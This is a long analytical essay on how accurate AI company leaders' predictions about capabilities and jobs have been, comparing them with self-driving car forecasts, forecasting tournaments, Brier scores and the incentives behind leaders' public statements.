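Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The prediction is hard to prove wrong, because "may" allows for nothing happening and one agent at one company could count as the first. Programmers did begin to use agents widely that year, though Karpathy thought that coding agents only began to work properly that December. The prediction was roughly right about when companies would start to use agents, but too early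 about a material change in output, at least outside programming.

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in the economy "in the not very distant future". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which quotes this, also quotes him as saying he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people can't. Neither statement is much of a forecast, because the first has no date and AlphaFold arguably met the second years earlier by predicting protein structures that biologists could not work out unaided.

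In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months, or by some point between February and August 2027. If he meant that AI would actually be doing these tasks, the prediction requires firms to adopt AI extremely quickly as well as AI that can do the work. Fewer than one in five American firms used AI at all when Brookings reviewed the evidence in 2026.

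In June Suleyman said he had meant that AI would help people complete tasks rather than replace their roles, according to Mousicos. The distinction between tasks and roles is reasonable, but he also weakened his original claim, because an AI that helps an accountant with a tax return hasn't fully automated the return. AI may well help with most office tasks by August 2027, but that would fulfil only the June version of his prediction.

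### How many jobs would go

The best-known prediction about jobs is a warning Amodei gave the news site Axios in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent in the next one to five years. American unemployment was a little over 4 percent at the time. His prediction can't be shown wrong before May 2030, and even then he could say that he had described only a possibility.

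Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear, as the warning predicts, without unemployment reaching 10 percent. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if unemployment rose from about 4 percent to 10 percent, about 10 million more people would be out of work. If it rose from 4 percent to 20 percent, about 27 million more would be. For the loss of half the entry-level office jobs to raise unemployment to 10 percent by itself, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs, or roughly one in eight of all jobs, and nobody who lost one could find other work. Otherwise, AI would also have to displace more experienced workers, or the people who lost their jobs would have to cut their spending enough to put others out of work.

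The employment gap among young workers in exposed occupations may be an early sign of what Amodei described, but it is much smaller than the loss of half their jobs, and AI may not have caused all of it. Mousicos reports that Altman had also expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by May 2026, and that he admitted his "intuitions were just off".

Coverage of the warning often leaves out its prediction about the unemployment rate, which would be the easiest part to check because governments already measure unemployment every month, while there is no agreed list of entry-level office jobs. For example, in an interview two months after the warning, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Alex Kantrowitz reminded Amodei that he had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but didn't mention a deadline or the unemployment rate.

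Amodei expects large job losses even though AI first made programmers more productive. His remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations help explain why. He thought AI would gradually take over the remaining "little islands" of human work until it could do everything people can, in every industry. This is close to Jones and Tonetti's weak-link argument, except that Amodei expects the weak links to disappear. He gave no date for this in March, but his May warning seems to require much of it to happen by 2030. The record of the coding forecast covers only the first stage, when people still had plenty left to do.

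### Self-driving cars

Technology executives made similar predictions about self-driving cars in the 2010s, and most of those deadlines have passed. Driving is a single, well-defined task that millions of people are paid to do, so self-driving cars give some idea of how long a capability takes to spread after it first works.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, gave volunteers in Phoenix rides with a safety driver from April 2017, and opened rides with no driver to the public there in October 2020 |
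| Mark Fields of Ford, August 2016 | Ford would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | No such service began, and Argo AI, the developer that Ford relied on, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all Lyft cars in 2021 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla never gave the demonstration |
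| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Elon Musk, July 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half the American population by the end of 2025 | Tesla offered rides only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |

Brin's prediction came closest. The Phoenix volunteers were ordinary people, and their rides began within the five years he predicted if cars with safety drivers count. If they don't, his prediction was about three years too early. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis also depends on what counts as one, because he was including cars that Tesla had already sold and expected to turn into taxis with a software update. Those cars existed in 2020, but they couldn't drive themselves.

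These executives were right that cars would drive themselves. By late 2025, Waymo was providing about 450,000 paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel. The executives' predictions were most wrong about scale. Five years after driverless taxis had opened to the public in one city, they were still doing a tiny share of the work. Uber was handling more than 250 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide at the time, over 500 for each Waymo ride.

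Office work may change faster than driving. A self-driving company has to buy cars, map streets and satisfy regulators in each new city, and one mistake can kill somebody. A company can offer a coding agent to every programmer on the day it comes out, and a programmer can usually undo its mistakes. Anthropic reached Amodei's 90 percent about a year late, while several driving predictions were still unfulfilled after five years or more. But Anthropic is an unusually favourable place to use AI. Hospitals and banks have to deal with safety rules and old systems, which makes their situation a little more like that of a self-driving company.

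### Which predictions have held up best

Leaders have done best when predicting a specific, limited capability that their own company was building. OpenAI met its target for a research intern, and Amodei's 2023 claim about an hour's conversation held up well. Neither prediction depended on customers changing how they worked. Of the broad predictions that AI would surpass people, only Musk's, for the end of 2025, has passed its deadline, and it was wrong.

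Predictions about the share of work AI would do have been less accurate on timing, and their accuracy has depended on whose work they covered. AI came to write 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, where the staff build the tool and have strong reasons to use it. At other companies, it was writing perhaps a third of the code about four months after the end of Amodei's three-to-six-month range. Zimmer's forecast for driving, where the share also depended on regulators and the cost of a fleet, was very far off.

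The large predictions about jobs are untested. The closest precedent is Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which he gave while working part-time at Google. The number of radiologists later grew, contrary to what his advice implied.

This ranking depends on a handful of AI predictions with known outcomes, and a few more would improve it considerably. Amodei's deadline for software engineering arrives in January 2027, and Suleyman's for office tasks arrives by August 2027. By the end of 2027, it should also be clear whether AI can do everything digital at a superhuman level, as Musk expects, and whether it is better than almost everyone at almost everything, as Amodei predicted at Davos. OpenAI's automated researcher is due in March 2028.

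## How predictions are scored, and how leaders compare with other forecasters

A fair score starts from a list of predictions that somebody compiled before knowing the outcomes, because anyone can make a company leader look prescient or foolish by choosing which remarks to quote. Each prediction needs an event that outsiders can recognise, a deadline and a probability. Somebody else also has to forecast the same events for comparison, because a forecaster's accuracy depends partly on how hard the questions are.

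AI companies and their leaders often make predictions without saying how likely they are. Anthropic has said that it expects AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. Redwood Research couldn't tell how likely Anthropic thought this was, because some of the company's statements suggest a chance of more than 50 percent and others suggest one closer to 25 percent. If no such systems exist by the middle of 2027, someone who gave them a 90 percent chance will have made a bad mistake, while someone who gave them a 25 percent chance will have made an ordinary one.

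### The Brier score

Forecasting researchers usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question gets 0.25.

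In March 2025, Amodei was 70 or 80 percent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would exist within about four years. If we read this as 75 percent by March 2029, we can compare it with a hypothetical sceptic's 20 percent. If the models exist by then, Amodei scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and the sceptic scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If they don't, Amodei scores 0.5625 and the sceptic scores 0.04.

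Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score, on which lower is better. If Amodei believes the chance is 75 percent, he should expect a score of 0.1875 from saying so, but 0.25 from claiming to be certain.

Telling two good forecasters apart takes many questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with ten AI forecasting programs on the site Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question on the site's scale, but if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935). Company leaders have made only a handful of AI predictions with known outcomes, so even a large difference in accuracy between two leaders could easily be luck.

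### Late or wrong

A hit-or-miss score counts a prediction as wrong if it comes true after its deadline. Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Suppose we judge this forecast only on Anthropic's own code, where AI's share probably passed 90 percent after 14 to 18 months, and compare Amodei with a sceptic who expected this to take three years. On whether it would happen within six months, Amodei was wrong and the sceptic was right. But if we measure how far off each date was, Amodei did better, because he was 8 to 12 months too early and the sceptic was 18 to 22 months too late.

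Which score is more useful depends on the decision. A firm that stopped hiring programmers because it expected to need none by September 2025 would have made a mistake, even if the forecast was only a year out. A labour ministry planning ten years ahead would have learned more from Amodei than from the sceptic. But nobody can measure a delay until the event happens. Tesla's promised drive from Los Angeles to New York without human help is years late and still hasn't happened.

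In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by how fast events moved compared with it. A score of 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. In the scenario, a leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure events moved about a third as fast as the scenario.

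Overall, the project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose by only 2.5 percentage points by the middle of 2025, compared with 13 in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted speed, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, rather than during 2027.

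The overall figure depends on the averaging method, because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The project preferred to average by category, which made its forecast look worse. It had also published a graph with an error. METR's time horizon for an 80 percent success rate was rising 1.04 times as fast as the project's forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the graph. A strict judge would use the 0.66 figure, because it compares progress with the published prediction.

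Progress has since caught up somewhat. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) found that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Scoring each prediction only as a hit or a miss would rarely show that a forecast with many missed dates had come this close.

### Scorecards and selection

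AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed 11, five of which had outcomes. All three of those made by company leaders were wrong: Amodei's on code, Musk's on AI smarter than any human and Altman's on agents joining the workforce. Hinton's prediction about radiologists was also wrong. The one that came true was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about the dangers of AI, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

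AI Forecast Ledger publishes a rule and dated evidence for each verdict, which makes its mistakes easy to find. For example, Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists, but the ledger's rule tests whether the number of radiologists fell. The site also added that prediction in June 2026, five years after its deadline, when the number of radiologists was already known. It also keeps changing its list, which had 12 predictions in August and 11 in September.

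Even with a fixed list, one success in five predictions would be weak evidence. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time would still get at most one right in about 19% of sets of five.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open. Its earliest entry is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, which is close to what company leaders claim now. So people who had good reason to understand the technology have been badly wrong about it before. But the archive can't show how often predictions fail, because it leaves out the successful ones.

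The archive and the ledger give opposite impressions of Yudkowsky. The archive lists two failed predictions by him about superintelligence, while the only successful prediction in the ledger is his. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg said that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to exceed human ability in vision, hearing, language and general cognition. The archive lists this as a failed forecast, but a company can set a goal without thinking it will probably reach it.

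On the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects predictions every year and grades them once their deadlines pass, which is fairer than listing only failures. Of the 11 predictions graded in the review of 2025, eight overestimated AI, one underestimated it, one was partly right and one was right. Marcus made the correct one, that no single AI system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year. Musk and Amodei are the only heads of large AI companies on the list, and the others include researchers, programmers and anonymous accounts.

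This result may exaggerate how much people overestimated what AI would do in 2025. As jessicata points out, people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive progress from AI. People who expect little to happen next year seldom announce it, and few others would share the announcement.

Scoring predictions as their deadlines pass can produce a bad record even when nobody picks out the bold ones. Suppose that 100 people each predict the year of some event, with five people choosing each year from 2021 to 2040, and that it happens in 2030. At the end of 2026, 30 of the deadlines have passed and all 30 predictions are wrong, even though the median guess of the whole group was almost exactly right. The guesses that were too late would not appear on the scorecard until 2030. Since many predictions about AGI have deadlines in the 2030s or later, scorecards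 in 2026 show far more of the predictions that were too early than of those that were too late.

### How other forecasters did

Asking everyone the same questions in advance avoids these problems, and the results look very different. Todd compared about 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and Todd thinks they did so only slightly.

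The table gives some of the forecasts Todd reviewed. The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

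| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
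| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most forecasters, so most of them were even further off. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, although it describes unusually rapid progress. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

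Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower progress than occurred. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent, the same amount of progress again may raise it to 8 percent, not 6.

Todd suggests expecting an event that a company leader promises in six months to take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code falls at the slow end of that range if it applies only to Anthropic. But Todd's range is a rule of thumb, not a score like the ones above. Leaders chose their own events and deadlines, so they could avoid subjects on which they had no idea what would happen. Forecasting panels, by contrast, had to answer questions written by others.

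The ranking may also be weak evidence of skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts on its panel expected much less progress than company leaders and much more than the public. They also tended to expect more than superforecasters where the two groups differed. AI then advanced faster than most people expected, so the most optimistic groups scored best. If progress had slowed in 2025, the leaders would have ranked last with the same forecasts.

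### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's review of a survey of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, found that their forecasts of AI progress were close on some benchmarks, too low on others, and too high on one. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual figure was 40.7 percent. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems in which 1 is a human expert's score, they expected 1.1 and the best result was 1.13. Their forecasts were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, but seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

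The survey's timing helped make its forecasts accurate. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and others answered afterwards. The earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was a score that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024. People with the same expertise could therefore appear to have underestimated progress or predicted it almost perfectly, depending on when they replied.

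The forecasters were much less accurate about what would happen outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, typical growth assumptions would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion at most. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

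By 2026 even people who followed AI closely were struggling to predict its progress. A forecast of METR's time horizon that Planned Obsolescence published in mid-January was clearly too low by early March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

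### Older contests

Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI tests for years before this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The experts' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters also underestimated progress on AI tests in a Metaculus tournament that paid prizes for accuracy.

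The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and climate change. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

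| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The observed score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.95 and the experts' is about 0.84. Both scores are very poor, and they are close together even though the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely, because the Brier score distinguishes poorly between very small probabilities. A logarithmic score distinguishes between them better, since it adds the same penalty each time a forecaster halves the probability they give to an event that then happens.

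The same advances in language models raised all the scores, so these results are not fully independent. The superforecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake about AI than to four separate ones. Across all the questions that had answers, they were about as accurate as the experts.

Forecasters do not always underestimate technology. Both groups in the tournament expected far more progress than occurred on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave dates for 32 AI milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed those dates after ChatGPT came out and judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right". The underestimates of 2025 and 2026 may reflect an unusually fast period, so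 it would be risky to assume that experts' dates for AGI are too late by the same proportion.

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. A company leader who is more accurate than a superforecaster may therefore only have assumed that the existing trend would continue.

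### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an important unsolved problem, like those on the Millennium Prize list, in about 2054, roughly 29 years later, according to Todd. In November 2026, less than two years after the survey, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the listed problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

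Alpöge guided the early stages, so whether AI "solved" the problem depends on the wording. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of these problems, and the proof clearly meets that condition. Todd, who had expected AI to be better at problems with known answers than at new ideas, gave a 7 percent chance of AI solving one by December 2027, for a Brier score of about 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

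Grading forecasts only as right or wrong can be misleading because it ignores how far off they were. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and jessicata's review correctly grades this as false. But his forecast was less than a year early, while the median researcher's date was about 28 years too late and can't be graded as a missed deadline until 2054.

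### Forecasts about jobs

According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. Some leaders, including Altman, had expected larger job losses. But many of those forecasters had greatly underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Correctly predicting employment doesn't prove that a forecaster understood how AI affects jobs. Someone who expected weak AI and therefore few job losses was right about employment for the wrong reason. Someone who expected very capable AI and slow adoption was right about both, but a score based on employment alone doesn't distinguish the two forecasters. Scoring forecasts of what will happen to work if AI reaches a given level, like those Karger and colleagues collected, would help.

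Little change is also the safest forecast for employment over a year or two. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would have predicted American employment well in most recent years, but it would have missed the pandemic job losses of 2020. Correctly predicting a normal 2026 would therefore give a labour ministry little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2035.

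Accuracy in forecasting AI's abilities is also a poor guide to who is right about work. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 test results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone may expect AGI late because they think little can be learned from test scores, not because they expect low ones. It considers this disagreement about test scores a crucial difference between Ege Erdil of Mechanize and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and expects AGI much sooner.

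Similarly, participants in the 2022 tournament who were more accurate on short-term questions did not differ consistently from less accurate participants in their views on the risk of human extinction. The tournament's next large set of questions can be scored in 2030 and includes one on labour force participation in rich countries. The organisers can then check whether the people who were least surprised by AI's progress were also better at forecasting its effect on work.

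## How much weight a company leader's prediction deserves

When a company leader says that AI will do most office jobs within a few years, a labour ministry has to decide how far to change its own estimate before it can know whether the prediction is right. It could discount the prediction as marketing, treat it as well informed but expect the change to take longer, or assess the argument regardless of who made it.

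### Marketing, early news or an argument

Marcus argues for discounting such predictions. He thinks Musk's predictions err in whichever direction raises Musk's share price, and that technology journalists repeat them without checking his record or questioning his motives, which political reporters would do. One of his examples is Musk's forecast of a billion humanoid robots, apparently five times as productive as people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was even close to 1 percent as productive as a person.

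Musk's missed dates make this convincing in his case, but the evidence against other leaders is weaker. In September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence. Marcus objects that in August 2025 Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. But superintelligence usually means AI far beyond the best human experts, so Altman could have believed both.

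People with no stake in AI's success also make bad predictions, so motives alone are not enough to judge a prediction by. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's correct forecast about mathematics. Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* checks the claims of Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026.

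People who think leaders are well informed but predict things too early adjust the leaders' dates instead of ignoring them. Todd's rule of thumb, for example, multiplies the predicted wait by up to three. This suits predictions about what AI can do, where leaders have overestimated progress only slightly. It would have failed for self-driving cars, because Musk allowed 14 months for Tesla's cross-country drive and even triple that time ran out in April 2020. For large job losses, there is no track record from which to calculate a correction.

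When a leader's whole argument is public, the ministry can judge it without considering who made it. Amodei's claim that AI will take over the remaining "little islands" of human work would be just as strong or weak if someone else had made it. But leaders sometimes rely on evidence that nobody outside the company can see, such as the results of a model in training. The ministry can't check that evidence, so it has to judge how reliable the speaker is.

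### How far one prediction should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can combine these views. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, and a company leader then predicts that it will. The ministry needs two further numbers: how likely the leader would be to say this if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Say these are 0.9 and 0.6. The new probability is

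(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27 percent

So the prediction raises the estimate from 20 percent to about 27 percent. If the leader had a 0.9 probability of making the prediction whether or not it was true, the estimate would stay at 0.18 / 0.90, or 20 percent.

The weight a company leader's prediction deserves depends on whether the leader would have said something different if the facts had been different. A sincere enthusiast who would expect rapid progress whatever the evidence is as uninformative as someone who predicts it to sell a product.

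By the same reasoning, an unexpected denial can be more informative than a prediction. With the original numbers, the leader has a 10 percent chance of not making the prediction if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. If the leader doesn't make the prediction, the ministry's estimate falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

Agreement among several leaders is weaker evidence than it seems, because their predictions aren't independent. The heads of AI companies follow the same published research, compete for the same investors and hear one another's interviews. If each leader had a 0.9 probability of making a prediction that was true and a 0.6 probability of making it if it was false, five independent predictions would raise the estimate from 20 percent to about 65 percent. But if the other four would have repeated whatever the first one said, the estimate should rise only to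 27 percent, as it would after one prediction.

The values 0.9 and 0.6 are only examples. To choose its own numbers, the ministry would have to consider what leaders gain by making a prediction and what they know that others don't.

### What leaders gain from boldness and from calm

A company that needs tens of billions of dollars for data centres has a financial reason to say that its product will soon do most of the world's work. Bold predictions also help with hiring, because many researchers want to work on whatever they think will matter most. Talking about danger can also attract recruits. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of his company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

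It is harder to say which predictions benefit a company when regulation is possible. Legislators who believe that powerful AI is close may pass rules that a large company can afford to follow but a small competitor can't. Critics call this regulatory capture, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei lists it with hype and "doomerism" among the accusations against Anthropic. But the same predictions could also lead to rules that cost Anthropic a great deal. Amodei's own proposals include outside testing and limits on how fast companies may let AI improve itself.

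Public opinion gives company leaders a reason to make reassuring predictions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports that more than 7,300 adults surveyed in October expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. A leader who tells these people that their jobs will disappear gives them a reason to demand restrictions, and investors who are about to buy shares dislike talk of restrictions.

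The most profitable message is therefore that AI will soon be extremely capable and that few people will lose their jobs, so the ministry should be most suspicious of bold claims about what AI can do and reassuring claims about employment. A warning about job losses is somewhat more credible because it runs against public opinion, though it also advertises AI to employers who would like to pay fewer salaries.

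### The softer warnings of 2026

Several leaders became more reassuring about jobs in mid-2026. Mousicos dates the change to May for Altman and Amodei and to June for Suleyman.

Altman told an audience at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now", but that the losses had not happened. Suleyman said people had misunderstood his February statement about automating most office tasks. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, reports Suleyman's new position that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs within 18 months, and treats this as a reversal. At about the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was urging companies to treat AI agents like employees.

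New evidence explains Altman's change of mind fairly well. He had expected job losses by a certain time, but when that time came, total employment had barely changed. He also admitted he had been wrong, which people are usually reluctant to do.

It explains Suleyman's much less well. Only four months had passed since his prediction, and its earliest deadline was still eight months away. He could hardly have learned much about 2027 from four months of employment data. The evidence about AI's abilities favoured his prediction, since GPT-5.5 had come out in April and matched professionals on most of GDPval's tasks. Suleyman may have expressed himself badly in February. If not, the most likely explanation is that his first statement had caused trouble.

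Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, before Suleyman made his bold claim, and published the results on 12 June. 64 percent feared that AI would lead to job losses. That fear was already widespread when he spoke, so it can't by itself explain why he withdrew the claim in June. Nor can a share sale, because Microsoft has been a public company since 1986.

Amodei is the best test of whether share sales make leaders sound calmer, because Anthropic first sold shares to the public that autumn. His September essay, published only weeks before the sale, listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks. Anthropic began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*. On 25 November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported his warning that AI could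 replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Even if Amodei had softened his message in May, he was warning about economic harm again around the time of the sale.

The November version may still be weaker than the original. "Some" jobs is less than the half he spoke of in May 2025, although news reports often change his wording. If the five years run from November 2026, they end 18 months later than those in his first warning.

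The leaders' messages fit both explanations because evidence and incentives pushed them in the same direction. AI improved quickly while employment held up, so an honest observer and a careful publicist would both have become bolder about AI and calmer about jobs. If employment in occupations exposed to AI began to fall sharply, a leader who follows the evidence would start warning again, while one who follows public opinion would have more reason than ever to stay reassuring.

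### What insiders can see

Leaders do know some things before anyone else, because they see models months before release and see how those models affect a company that uses them for nearly everything. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and gave this as a reason for changing his mind about slowing down. METR later estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Someone who believed Amodei in September would have been some weeks ahead of the published evidence.

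*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes some of what insiders had been watching. By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts than before. Even those in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so many began building tools to monitor the agents instead. Managers now look more for judgement and independence in new employees and less for technical expertise.

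These observations partly support the remaining-work position. Human attention has become a weak link at the company where AI does the most, and people there are still busy. The observations are weak evidence about a hospital or a building firm, whose work Anthropic's managers see no better than anyone else.

Marcus (2026) makes a similar distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He discusses Jacob Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and then warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people inside these companies think, but doesn't treat him as an authority on whether they are right. The same distinction applies to chief executives. Amodei can report what an unreleased model does on a test, but he is an outsider to labour economics when he predicts the unemployment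 rate.

Some of this private knowledge may also become public. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. If they could publish freely, the ministry would not have to guess as much about what a leader knows.

### Knowledge or self-selection

Sacher and colleagues found that 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded, but only 39 percent of American adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This could mean that people who work closely with AI know how it will develop, or that people who already believed in rapid progress went to work at Anthropic.

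Some of the difference comes from how Anthropic asked. It polled 1,334 employees internally, while the 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join (Park, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study). The adults could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 percent did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If they had counted them as not expecting a discovery, the public figure would have been between 31 and 34 percent. Staff could skip a question but couldn't answer "don't know".

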